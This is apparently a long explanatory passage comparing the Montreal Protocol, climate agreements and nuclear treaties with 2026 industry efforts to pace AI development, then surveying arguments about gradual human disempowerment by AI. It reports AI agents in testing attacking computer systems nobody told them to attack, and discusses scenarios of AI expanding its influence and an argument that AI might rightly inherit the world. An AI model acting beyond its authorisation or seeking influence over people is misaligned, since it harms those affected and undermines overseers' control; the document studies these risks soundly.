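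Scientists can check the treaty's results by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, though countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022*, countries have phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls. If they continue to comply, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The size of the Antarctic hole still varies widely from year to year with the weather.

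Luck also helped. Substitutes were cheaper than industry had feared. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers might have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought it could have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

### Why the same approach has done less for the climate

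Governments tried to repeat this success with greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice.

Anyone can estimate a country's emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns, so measurement is not the main obstacle. Nearly every firm and household uses fossil fuels, so the decision lies with billions of people and many governments that depend on their votes. The biggest difference from Montreal is the payoff. Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. More recent work puts the damage from climate change higher, so the true gap was probably smaller, but a country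 that cuts its emissions still pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. A trade ban like Montreal's would also cost the countries imposing it far more, because almost all goods take energy to make.

Fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 were more than 60 percent above their 1990 level, but collective action has still had some effect. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5°C in its estimates at the time of the Paris Agreement. Much of that improvement came from solar panels and batteries, whose prices fell as countries subsidised them for their own reasons. Like DuPont's substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, cheap clean power lets a country cut its emissions without having to trust others to do the same.

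### From the Baruch Plan to nuclear inspections

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations to prevent any nation from having nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. No state could veto punishment for a violation. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union responded with a plan for states to destroy all nuclear weapons first and agree on inspection afterwards.

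In effect, only two governments had to agree, but each plan required one of them to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the Americans still had theirs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way to check what was happening in a closed country. A state that cheated successfully might have had the only bombs in the world. Baruch's plan went to a vote in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that denied him the bomb.

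The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required less. Five states kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep accounts of nuclear material. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, before a state could turn it into one. The timing of inspections follows the same reasoning as the repeated dilemma, in which restraint survived if rivals could discover cheating within a few rounds.

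Inspectors at first saw only what states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. From 1997 a new protocol gave them wider access in the states that accepted it.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low. Many states that signed it did not want a bomb, and allies such as West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work on weapons in the 1970s, and both had a lot to lose by refusing. Enriching uranium also takes large plants and rare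 skills, which limited who could build a bomb and made inspection workable.

The treaty has done much less to restrain the states that already had weapons. The last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026.

### The attempt to pace AI

In the same month, Anthropic, which makes Claude, rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models predict this behavior from a company that would have to stop alone.

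By the summer of 2026 the industry was talking about slowing down together. The idea got its name from a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models. That summer, AI agents being tested attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI paused some of its training. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race behind a safety car. Race officials can penalise any driver who overtakes the safety car, but Siegler noted that the AI industry had no formal agreement to slow down.

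In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in September for slowing AI development. He wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a more capable group of agents could have done enormous damage in an incident like the summer's. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

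Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, but the endorsements were limited. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to pacing and to the evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Neither accepted the whole plan. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, also disagreed with the call to slow down.

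President Trump also opposed a slowdown, but on 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on safety. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) explains that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee these measures. The accord sets no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four promises limits how fast a company may develop its models. Zuckerberg praised the accord, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and could do so without changing his position on a slowdown.

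A few days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, in which Washington calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. Before a summit in China in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing testing methods. Mint's account, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, lists no aim of limiting development. After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the summit included this. Trump said on the same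 trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### What changed in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, by which he meant how far a model behaves as people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones.

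According to the same report, METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had let examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year minus six weeks still yields as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so the real loss is probably less than six weeks' worth of progress.

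In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but now asked for a law. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the pace of development and the use of AI to improve itself. Under one proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic began with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Like the five-second halt in the flash crash, these waits pause the system so that slower controllers can catch up. If a new model needed four months to help produce its successor, a three-month wait could stretch the cycle to seven months. The effect would be smaller if the company could work nearly as well with its older models during the wait.

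A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had safeguards for one level before moving to the next. To track ability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. According to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently and so cannot easily compare results. OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

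### Which of the earlier conditions hold

As with CFCs, few parties have to agree, since a handful of American companies and two governments could set the pace for now. But companies that agree among themselves to hold back may be breaking competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. The pricing programs that raised profits by holding back did so at their customers' expense, and the White House's former AI adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that protect it from rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts Sacks's accusation, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is loud and public. Congress could remove the legal risk by passing a law, but the president has promised not to stifle the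 industry.

Verification has started, but it covers little. METR's access to Anthropic is close to what Ostrom meant by monitoring, except that METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It does accept that the schedule moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a check that does not depend on a company's goodwill. It argues that governments could cap the computing power used for AI and enforce the cap through the few firms that make specialised chips. That would be somewhat like accounting for plutonium. However, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays at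 roughly 8 kilograms, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so the cap would have to keep falling.

It is harder to say how much a company gains by defecting. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, which suggests investors were less worried, but a major share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks slower development would suit the laboratories, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. If he is right, their position resembles DuPont's in 1986, when a company could welcome limits that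 also bound its competitors. The comparison fails if one of the laboratories expects a permanent advantage from developing more advanced models first.

China's position also recalls the Baruch Plan. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting its access to advanced chips, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. From Beijing, this looks like an invitation to accept second place permanently. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal too, but it offered reactors and a promise of disarmament to the states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. So far the Americans have offered China talks and a channel for reporting accidents. These are useful and require little of either side, but they don't give either a reason to slow down.

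People have been lucky so far. The summer's incident did little damage, and people outside the companies found out about it quickly, whereas the Antarctic ozone hole had been growing for years before anyone reported it.

### Control forming, or nobody able to stop

Optimists can point out that most successful regimes began weak. The Montreal Protocol at first required a cut in CFCs of only half, and inspectors checked nuclear material for years before the treaty that made their work important. In AI, several competitors have now publicly stated a common goal, and at least one has let outsiders check its work. Two have given something up to slow down. Amodei also believes competition can spread good practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it.

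The same statements can also show how little each company can do alone. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and its chief executive still thinks a pause is infeasible. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would call for rules that bind everyone and keep racing until it got them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which pushes its competitors to go faster as well as to be more careful.

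Both accounts predict public calls for coordination, so the calls don't show which is right. Better evidence would be a company holding back while a rival released something stronger, or an outside body stopping a company that wanted to continue. Anthropic's delay might have provided the first kind, but it was short, and the company released other new models during it. By the beginning of December, some companies had agreed that they shared a problem, and one had let another party check its activity, but nobody outside the companies had a procedure for setting the pace or a penalty for exceeding it.

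## How AI could weaken people's influence over economies, states and cultures

AI companies want to slow down mainly to prevent sudden disasters, such as an attack by a large group of agents. But people could also lose influence slowly, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen as AI replaces people in the systems that now need them. People might eventually be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

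### Why economies and states serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The systems also need people's labour, taxes, military service and attention, so they have to keep people alive and fairly willing to cooperate. A shop, for example, needs staff who turn up and customers with money, whether or not any of them are trying to influence it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may matter more than deliberate steering, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

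If AI does people's work more cheaply, it removes the need for their labor and also weakens the influence they exert deliberately. Strikers have no leverage over an employer who can easily replace them, and a boycott does little if the boycotters have little to spend. AI may also be better than people at pursuing harmful aims that a system already rewards. For example, a media company that profits from videos people cannot stop watching could use AI to make the videos more compelling.

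People could lose influence even if no AI system sought power or deceived anyone. The loss could result from choices that look sensible to the managers, ministers and customers who make them, as buying snowmobiles did to the reindeer herders. The argument assumes only that people have influence they could lose, not that they control society today, which some writers deny.

### Two earlier versions

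In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected machine learning to help people "get what we can measure" at the expense of what they cannot measure, and doubted that catastrophe would come from a malicious system suddenly overpowering everyone. Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. The system could pay for a patrol that prevents five burglaries, three of which the victims would have reported. For the same money, it could make the reporting form so tedious that ten victims give up. The tedious form reduces reported burglaries by more, but it doesn't prevent any burglaries.

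Even without AI, human institutions often pursue a number at the expense of its purpose, as American colleges did with multiple-choice tests. Christiano's argument therefore depends on machine learning making the problem much worse. The post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies this as the central claim and questions whether it is likely enough to worry about. Christiano also warned that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence, but gradual disempowerment could happen without such systems.

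The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a different route in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His stories end in human extinction, though no single person or machine causes it. In one, companies automate their work to speed it up, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because they respond faster. Eventually, automated mining, manufacturing and power companies trade with one another in a "production web" that needs no human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people.

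These companies could poison their shareholders' air even while serving them faithfully, because the shareholders would be in the same trap as the herders on Hardin's pasture. They might all want cleaner air while each preferred their own company to keep producing.

### The economy

Most economic activity today consists of people making things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues report that the share paid to labour has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer's coffee mostly out of self-interest, and she can pay for it mainly because she also does work that somebody wants.

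Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. AI may compete with them in those tasks too. A company that has people check every decision could lose business to one that does not. The law also favors software over workers, because employers pay social contributions on wages but not on software. If a worker costs 100 in wages and 25 in contributions, a program that does the same job for 120 will replace her, even though her wage is lower than the program's price. When people expect a skill to lose its value, fewer learn it, so employers come to depend on machines sooner.

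As AI automates more work, wages may rise for years before they fall. Machines that speed up part of a job make workers more productive as long as the rest still needs people. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A decade of rising pay would therefore not rule out a later collapse.

People could also become richer while losing influence. Suppose people do all the spending in an economy, and it totals 100. The economy then grows to 3,000, and people receive 300 of that from shares, pensions and state payments and spend it all. If prices stay the same, they can buy three times as much as before, but they now account for only a tenth of companies' sales. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

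It could become absolute, with people struggling to meet basic needs, if they had to bid against machines for something whose supply cannot grow. If everybody in the example spends the same fraction of their money on land, people can afford only a tenth of the land. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said he expects a long and comfortable period first, in which people enjoy cheap goods and services while the machine economy grows. Later, he said, others might regard a family's acre of land as a waste, because the same land and energy could run millions of digital minds.

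The example assumes that something other than people spends the remaining 2,700. Today people own companies, directly or through pension funds, and receive the profits. One of the main disputes about the hypothesis is whether human owners would keep that income.

### The state

Because governments need tax revenue, even a selfish government has a reason to look after taxpayers. Suppose schooling costs the state £60,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by £200,000. If the state taxes that increase at 40 percent, it receives £80,000, a gain of £20,000. If AI halves the increase in earnings, the state receives only £40,000 and loses £20,000. Parents can still vote for schools, but the state no longer has a financial reason of its own to fund them.

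Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would have less to fear from such refusals or from protests. If AI drafted and interpreted much of the law, citizens might also need AI to understand their rights.

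These changes could be popular at first. Kulveit and colleagues expect that an automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI for guidance on which laws to pass and what existing ones meant. Other countries would be automating too, so a government that wanted to keep people in these roles might fear falling behind in war or trade.

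### Do states serve people because they need them?

The argument about the state depends on a historical claim. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". But the cotton planters of the American South needed enslaved workers, whose lives were very bad. Being needed helps people only if they are free to withhold what others need from them, whether by leaving, organising or refusing, and the planters used violence to prevent that.

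Most pensioners do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. This is some evidence that votes can protect people without economic leverage. But taxes on workers pay for much of that spending, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Neither would be true in a society where machines did nearly all the work.

Oil is a closer comparison, because a government that sells oil can fund itself with little tax. Political scientists call countries that rely on such income "rentier states". Kulveit and colleagues cite them as states that depend less on their citizens and can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that it does not.

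The question is hard to settle because oil states differ from other countries in more than oil. Monarchs ruled much of the Persian Gulf before anyone drilled there, so the region's lack of democracy today cannot be due entirely to oil. Comparing a country before and after it found oil avoids part of this problem. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. Countries that were undemocratic both before and after are harder to learn from, because they might have become democratic without the oil.

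An oil state does not have to tax people much, but it still needs them as soldiers, police and officials. If oil income alone weakens democracy, AI that also replaced the soldiers and officials could plausibly do more damage. If it does not, the state's remaining needs may have protected its citizens, or the theory may be wrong. Ross's finding would therefore support Kulveit and colleagues' argument more than Haber and Menaldo's would weaken it. This asymmetry is also a weakness in the argument, because it leaves the main claim about AI without a direct historical test.

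### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of practices, beliefs and works that compete for attention and spread from person to person. Some spread because they are useful, as recipes are, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Both kinds have needed people to spread them, which has limited the harm they could do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. If machines could keep an idea in circulation, it could outlast its human followers and might do them more harm.

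AI already helps people write and keeps some of them company. Kulveit and colleagues expect more of this because AI companions can be endlessly patient and personal in a way people cannot. Once many people use AI to create and find things, those who do not may feel left out. AI could also quickly test many versions of a message to find the one that is hardest to resist. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and online propaganda, and they would have less time to learn to recognise each new technique.

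An early case involved Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes called itself Sydney and was moody and hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and these accounts became part of later models' training text. Kulveit and colleagues report that another company's model, Llama 3.1, could readily imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) treats the case as a small example of machines taking over the processes by which people make and pass on culture. The case shows how a pattern can pass from one model to another through human culture. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney entertaining or alarming, and they could still respond to it, as AI companies did when they changed their products to suppress it.

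Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous area because people might not notice that they were losing influence over it. People notice when they cannot find work, but if AI changed what they want, they might be content with the result. This could happen, but the claim is hard to test because someone who believes it can treat complaints about AI as evidence of harm and the absence of complaints as evidence of deeper harm. Winner made a similar objection to Ellul's account of technique. Researchers could test the claim more fairly by asking people what they want from a product before they start using it, while they are using it, and some time after they stop.

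### How the loss could spread

People often use one system to correct another, as when a government regulates an industry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the system being corrected can just as easily influence the one correcting it. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies with much larger profits could do the same to weaken limits on automation, which would increase their profits further.

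A remedy for one loss of influence can also cause another. Suppose machines take over most jobs and the government taxes the machines' owners to pay everyone an income. People can then buy what they need, but they rely on politicians to keep paying them, while the government no longer relies on their taxes. Duvenaud adds that citizens living on a fixed fund would have to compete for portions of it, like baby birds calling for food. A government could avoid some of this by giving everyone shares in companies instead, though it would still have to protect people's right to own those shares.

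*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a computer simulation to link such feedbacks across the economy, politics and culture. In the simulation, people irreversibly lose the capacity to govern within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. The simulation illustrates how feedback could work, but these figures depend on equations and settings that Sahoo chose and are not evidence of how long a real society would have.

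### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection is that people would resist losing influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up this loss but neglect feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them and form movements, and their opponents organise in response. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. Jedlička thinks AI could similarly divide societies between people who depend on it for their living and people it has displaced.

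Jedlička also doubts that AI would have the same effect everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies. Some countries might limit automation after others had accepted it. People who expected AI to replace them might even react before it could. Jedlička calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it is powerful enough to change how AI develops.

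The historical cases offer only partial support. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry mechanised anyway. The Swing rioters did better. In some areas farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back, perhaps partly because the machines saved them less where winter labour was cheap. Hollywood writers, whom the studios still needed, won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. All three cases suggest that resistance works best while employers still need the people resisting or gain little from replacing them.

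A simple model shows why the timing matters. Let h be people's influence as a share of what they have today. Each year automation removes an amount a, while opposition wins some influence back. Opposition needs both a grievance, which grows as influence falls, and leverage, which shrinks. One way to write this is

h(t+1) = h(t) − a + b·h(t)·(1 − h(t)),

where b is the strength of the opposition. With b = 0.2, opposition can win back at most 5 percentage points a year, when half of people's influence has gone. If automation removes 4 points a year, the decline stops with 72 percent of the original influence left. If it removes 6 points a year, influence falls to nothing in about 50 years, compared with 17 years without any opposition.

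Jedlička and Kulveit's group could both be right about the mechanisms and still disagree about the outcome, because a small difference in the pressure to automate determines which outcome occurs. Nobody knows the values of a and b, and real conflicts are less orderly than the model. In the second case, people's influence falls by only about a point a year around the halfway mark, so they might think the decline was almost over just as their leverage began to run out. Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

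Opposition could also make things worse. Duvenaud told Wiblin that governments tolerate protests today partly because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing else to do and could use AI to organise, he thinks governments would restrict their freedom in order to survive. Wiblin noted that people would then be losing power even as they became better at making trouble. Duvenaud agreed, and said this ability to make trouble would be the reason for the crackdown. Whether a government could carry out the crackdown would depend partly on how many of its soldiers were still human.

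### Owners, voters and advisers

Owning the machines might not be enough for people to keep their influence. Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings likewise began with nearly absolute power and ended as figureheads. If a small group of people owned an economy they did not understand, the people or machines running it might stop respecting their rights.

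The comparison with landed aristocrats shows that ownership does not guarantee lasting wealth, but it does not show that the owners of AI would lose out in the same way. Many aristocrats owned land while the new wealth came from factories, whereas the owners of AI companies would own the source of the growth. Many landed families also stayed rich for generations. Even Duvenaud, who puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small share. But if human owners did keep their wealth, they might be a small minority, in which case humans would still hold economic power in one sense but most people would have none.

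Voters could respond by taxing AI companies and requiring that people, rather than AI, make important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them mainly to delay the loss of human influence. Companies will try harder to avoid a rule the more money it costs them. A country that keeps such a rule alone may fall behind other countries, just as a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. The lasting differences between Swedish and American taxes suggest that competition leaves countries some choice, but neither country has had to compete with an economy that needed hardly any workers.

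Loyal AI advisers are a newer possibility. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the objection that advanced AI could help people solve the problem. A good adviser could explain a thousand-page bill to a voter or warn her that a policy would leave her powerless. Such advisers might also help millions of people negotiate an agreement and check that others were keeping to it.

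AI advisers that each serve one person well could still lead everyone into a prisoner's dilemma. For example, they might correctly tell each shopkeeper to replace her staff because her competitors are about to replace theirs. To prevent that, the advisers would have to negotiate with one another and be able to enforce their agreements. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise effective protests. If citizens had to use weaker systems than those used by the state and large companies, better advice might not restore their influence.

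### Would a peaceful loss be bad?

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and economics, accepts most of the argument and thinks people will probably lose their dominant position even if AI develops slowly and peacefully. He does not think this would necessarily be bad. Parents expect their children to inherit the world, and he thinks people could come to see sophisticated AI systems as deserving to inherit it too. He also reads the history of the aristocracy differently. Many individual aristocrats gained from industry even as their class declined. People today might likewise benefit from AI and perhaps eventually join it by copying their minds into computers.

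This view depends on AI systems having lives that matter for their own sake. If they felt nothing, they could not benefit from being given the future. Nobody can yet tell whether an AI system has experiences. Even if some do, competition might favour others that grew faster, whatever their lives were like. Duvenaud replies that people do not have to settle the question now, because if existing people keep control, they can still decide later to share the future with AI, but they could not reverse a handover that competition had already brought about.

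Barnett could answer that people who keep all the control will judge the matter in their own favour, as aristocrats might have done. That bias is a real problem if AI systems have interests or soon will, but it is a weaker reason for accepting an outcome that neither people nor AI systems have chosen. Even a peaceful transfer of control could leave some people poor or unprotected, so anyone defending it has to say what those people would be owed.

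### What can people measure?

The disagreement about h would be easier to settle if someone could measure people's influence directly. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate measures for the economy, culture and the state. Labour's share of income is the most familiar measure, and statisticians already publish it. A large and lasting fall from the usual 60 percent in the United States would suggest that the American economy depended less on people's work.

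Labour's share of income can fall without workers becoming poorer. If everyone's pay stays the same, totalling 60, while AI grows the economy from 100 to 140, labour's share falls from 60 to 43 percent. A steady share does not prove that people still make the decisions, since a manager who approves whatever a program recommends draws the same salary as one who decides for herself. A few very highly paid AI engineers could also keep labour's share up while many other people lost their jobs.

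Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour and other capital. This would help show where income was going, but GDP counts work at its price. If a program does for £500 what an accountant used to do for £50,000, its contribution looks a hundred times smaller, even though it has replaced her completely. AI's share of GDP would therefore have to be reported with a count of the tasks and spending decisions that companies had handed over to AI.

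Government officials could record how many decisions about benefits, visas or policing they base on automated recommendations. That number alone is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. Suppose an official sees 1,000 recommendations and overrules 10. If 10 were wrong, she may have caught every mistake, but if 50 were wrong, she missed at least 40. An auditor could test how well she catches mistakes by adding some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many she rejects.

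In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and it used software to help choose whom to investigate. Harsh laws and decisions by officials caused much of the harm, so a measure of automation would have captured only part of the problem. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in 2021. Voters and the press still had influence, but it took effect years too late for many families.

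Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how complex laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can understand them. But laws can grow more complex for ordinary reasons, such as a new tax relief or safety rule. Asking a sample of citizens to work out their rights from the text, with and without help from AI, would test understanding more directly.

One measure of AI's influence on culture is the share of songs, articles or videos that machines made, but that share depends on whether researchers count works or the attention they get. Suppose listeners play each of 100 human songs 1,000 times and each of 900 machine-made songs 10 times. Machines then made 90 percent of the songs but account for 8 percent of the listening. Sahoo therefore weights works by the attention they get. This weighting still would not show who wrote a song that a person began and a program finished, or whether listeners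 chose a song themselves or a program played it for them.

Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four measures: how much of culture people make, how much they select, how often they interact with other people rather than AI, and how diverse AI's output is. With equal weights, scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 give an index of 0.75. If people's share of selection halves to 0.2 while diversity rises to 1, the index is still 0.75, although software now makes half of the choices that people used to make. Sahoo would therefore require a review whenever any one of the four measures fell too far, which would catch this case.

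All these measures record what people are doing now, but control also includes being able to change course later. Institutions could test this ability with a drill. A city that used software to decide parking appeals could hand them back to its staff for a month and see how many they decided correctly and on time. If the staff could not cope, the city would know it had lost the ability to go back, even if residents were happy with the software. Such a drill would be much harder to run for an electricity grid or an army, where a failure could kill people.

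## Whether humanity ever had control that AI could take away

A city whose staff can no longer decide parking appeals has lost an ability it used to have. Many warnings about AI make a much larger claim, that humanity could lose control of its future. Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, finds this claim unclear because he doubts that humanity has ever controlled its future. His argument has five steps, of which he leaves the first unstated:

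1. People control their long-run future only if they choose its main features and their choice brings those features about.
2. Nobody chose the main features of the past ten thousand years. No one decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would become more complex, that slavery would become common or that disease would spread. Nobody really chose the modern world either.
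3. Competition and random drift did most of the work.
4. As long as competition stays strong or drift stays substantial, no generation can choose the future.
5. So no generation has controlled the future, and it is unclear what AI would take away.

Garfinkel allows some exceptions, such as the early Christians, who had a lasting influence on society. A critic added that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, even where climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that such differences matter, but he thinks technology and economics matter more over longer periods. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

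The first step sets a very high bar, because a generation can influence its future while falling far short of choosing it. Delegates wrote the American constitution, campaigners fought slavery, and health workers eradicated smallpox. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) lists such efforts and adds that they all had important consequences nobody expected. If control comes in degrees, humanity has had some and could lose it.

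Garfinkel suggests three sharper versions of the worry:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating closely and making some decisions permanent, and might miss it.

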